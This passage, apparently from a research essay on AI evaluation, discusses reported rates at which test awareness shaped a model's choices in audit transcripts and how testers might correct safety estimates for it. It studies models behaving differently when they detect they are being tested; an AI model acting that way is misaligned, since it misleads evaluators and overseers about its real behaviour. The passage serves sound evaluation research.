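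The correction requires more than knowing how often a model detects tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. A tester would need that information to estimate q₁ for the model under test. One way to get it is to compare the same behaviour in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but an unreleased model has little real use to compare.
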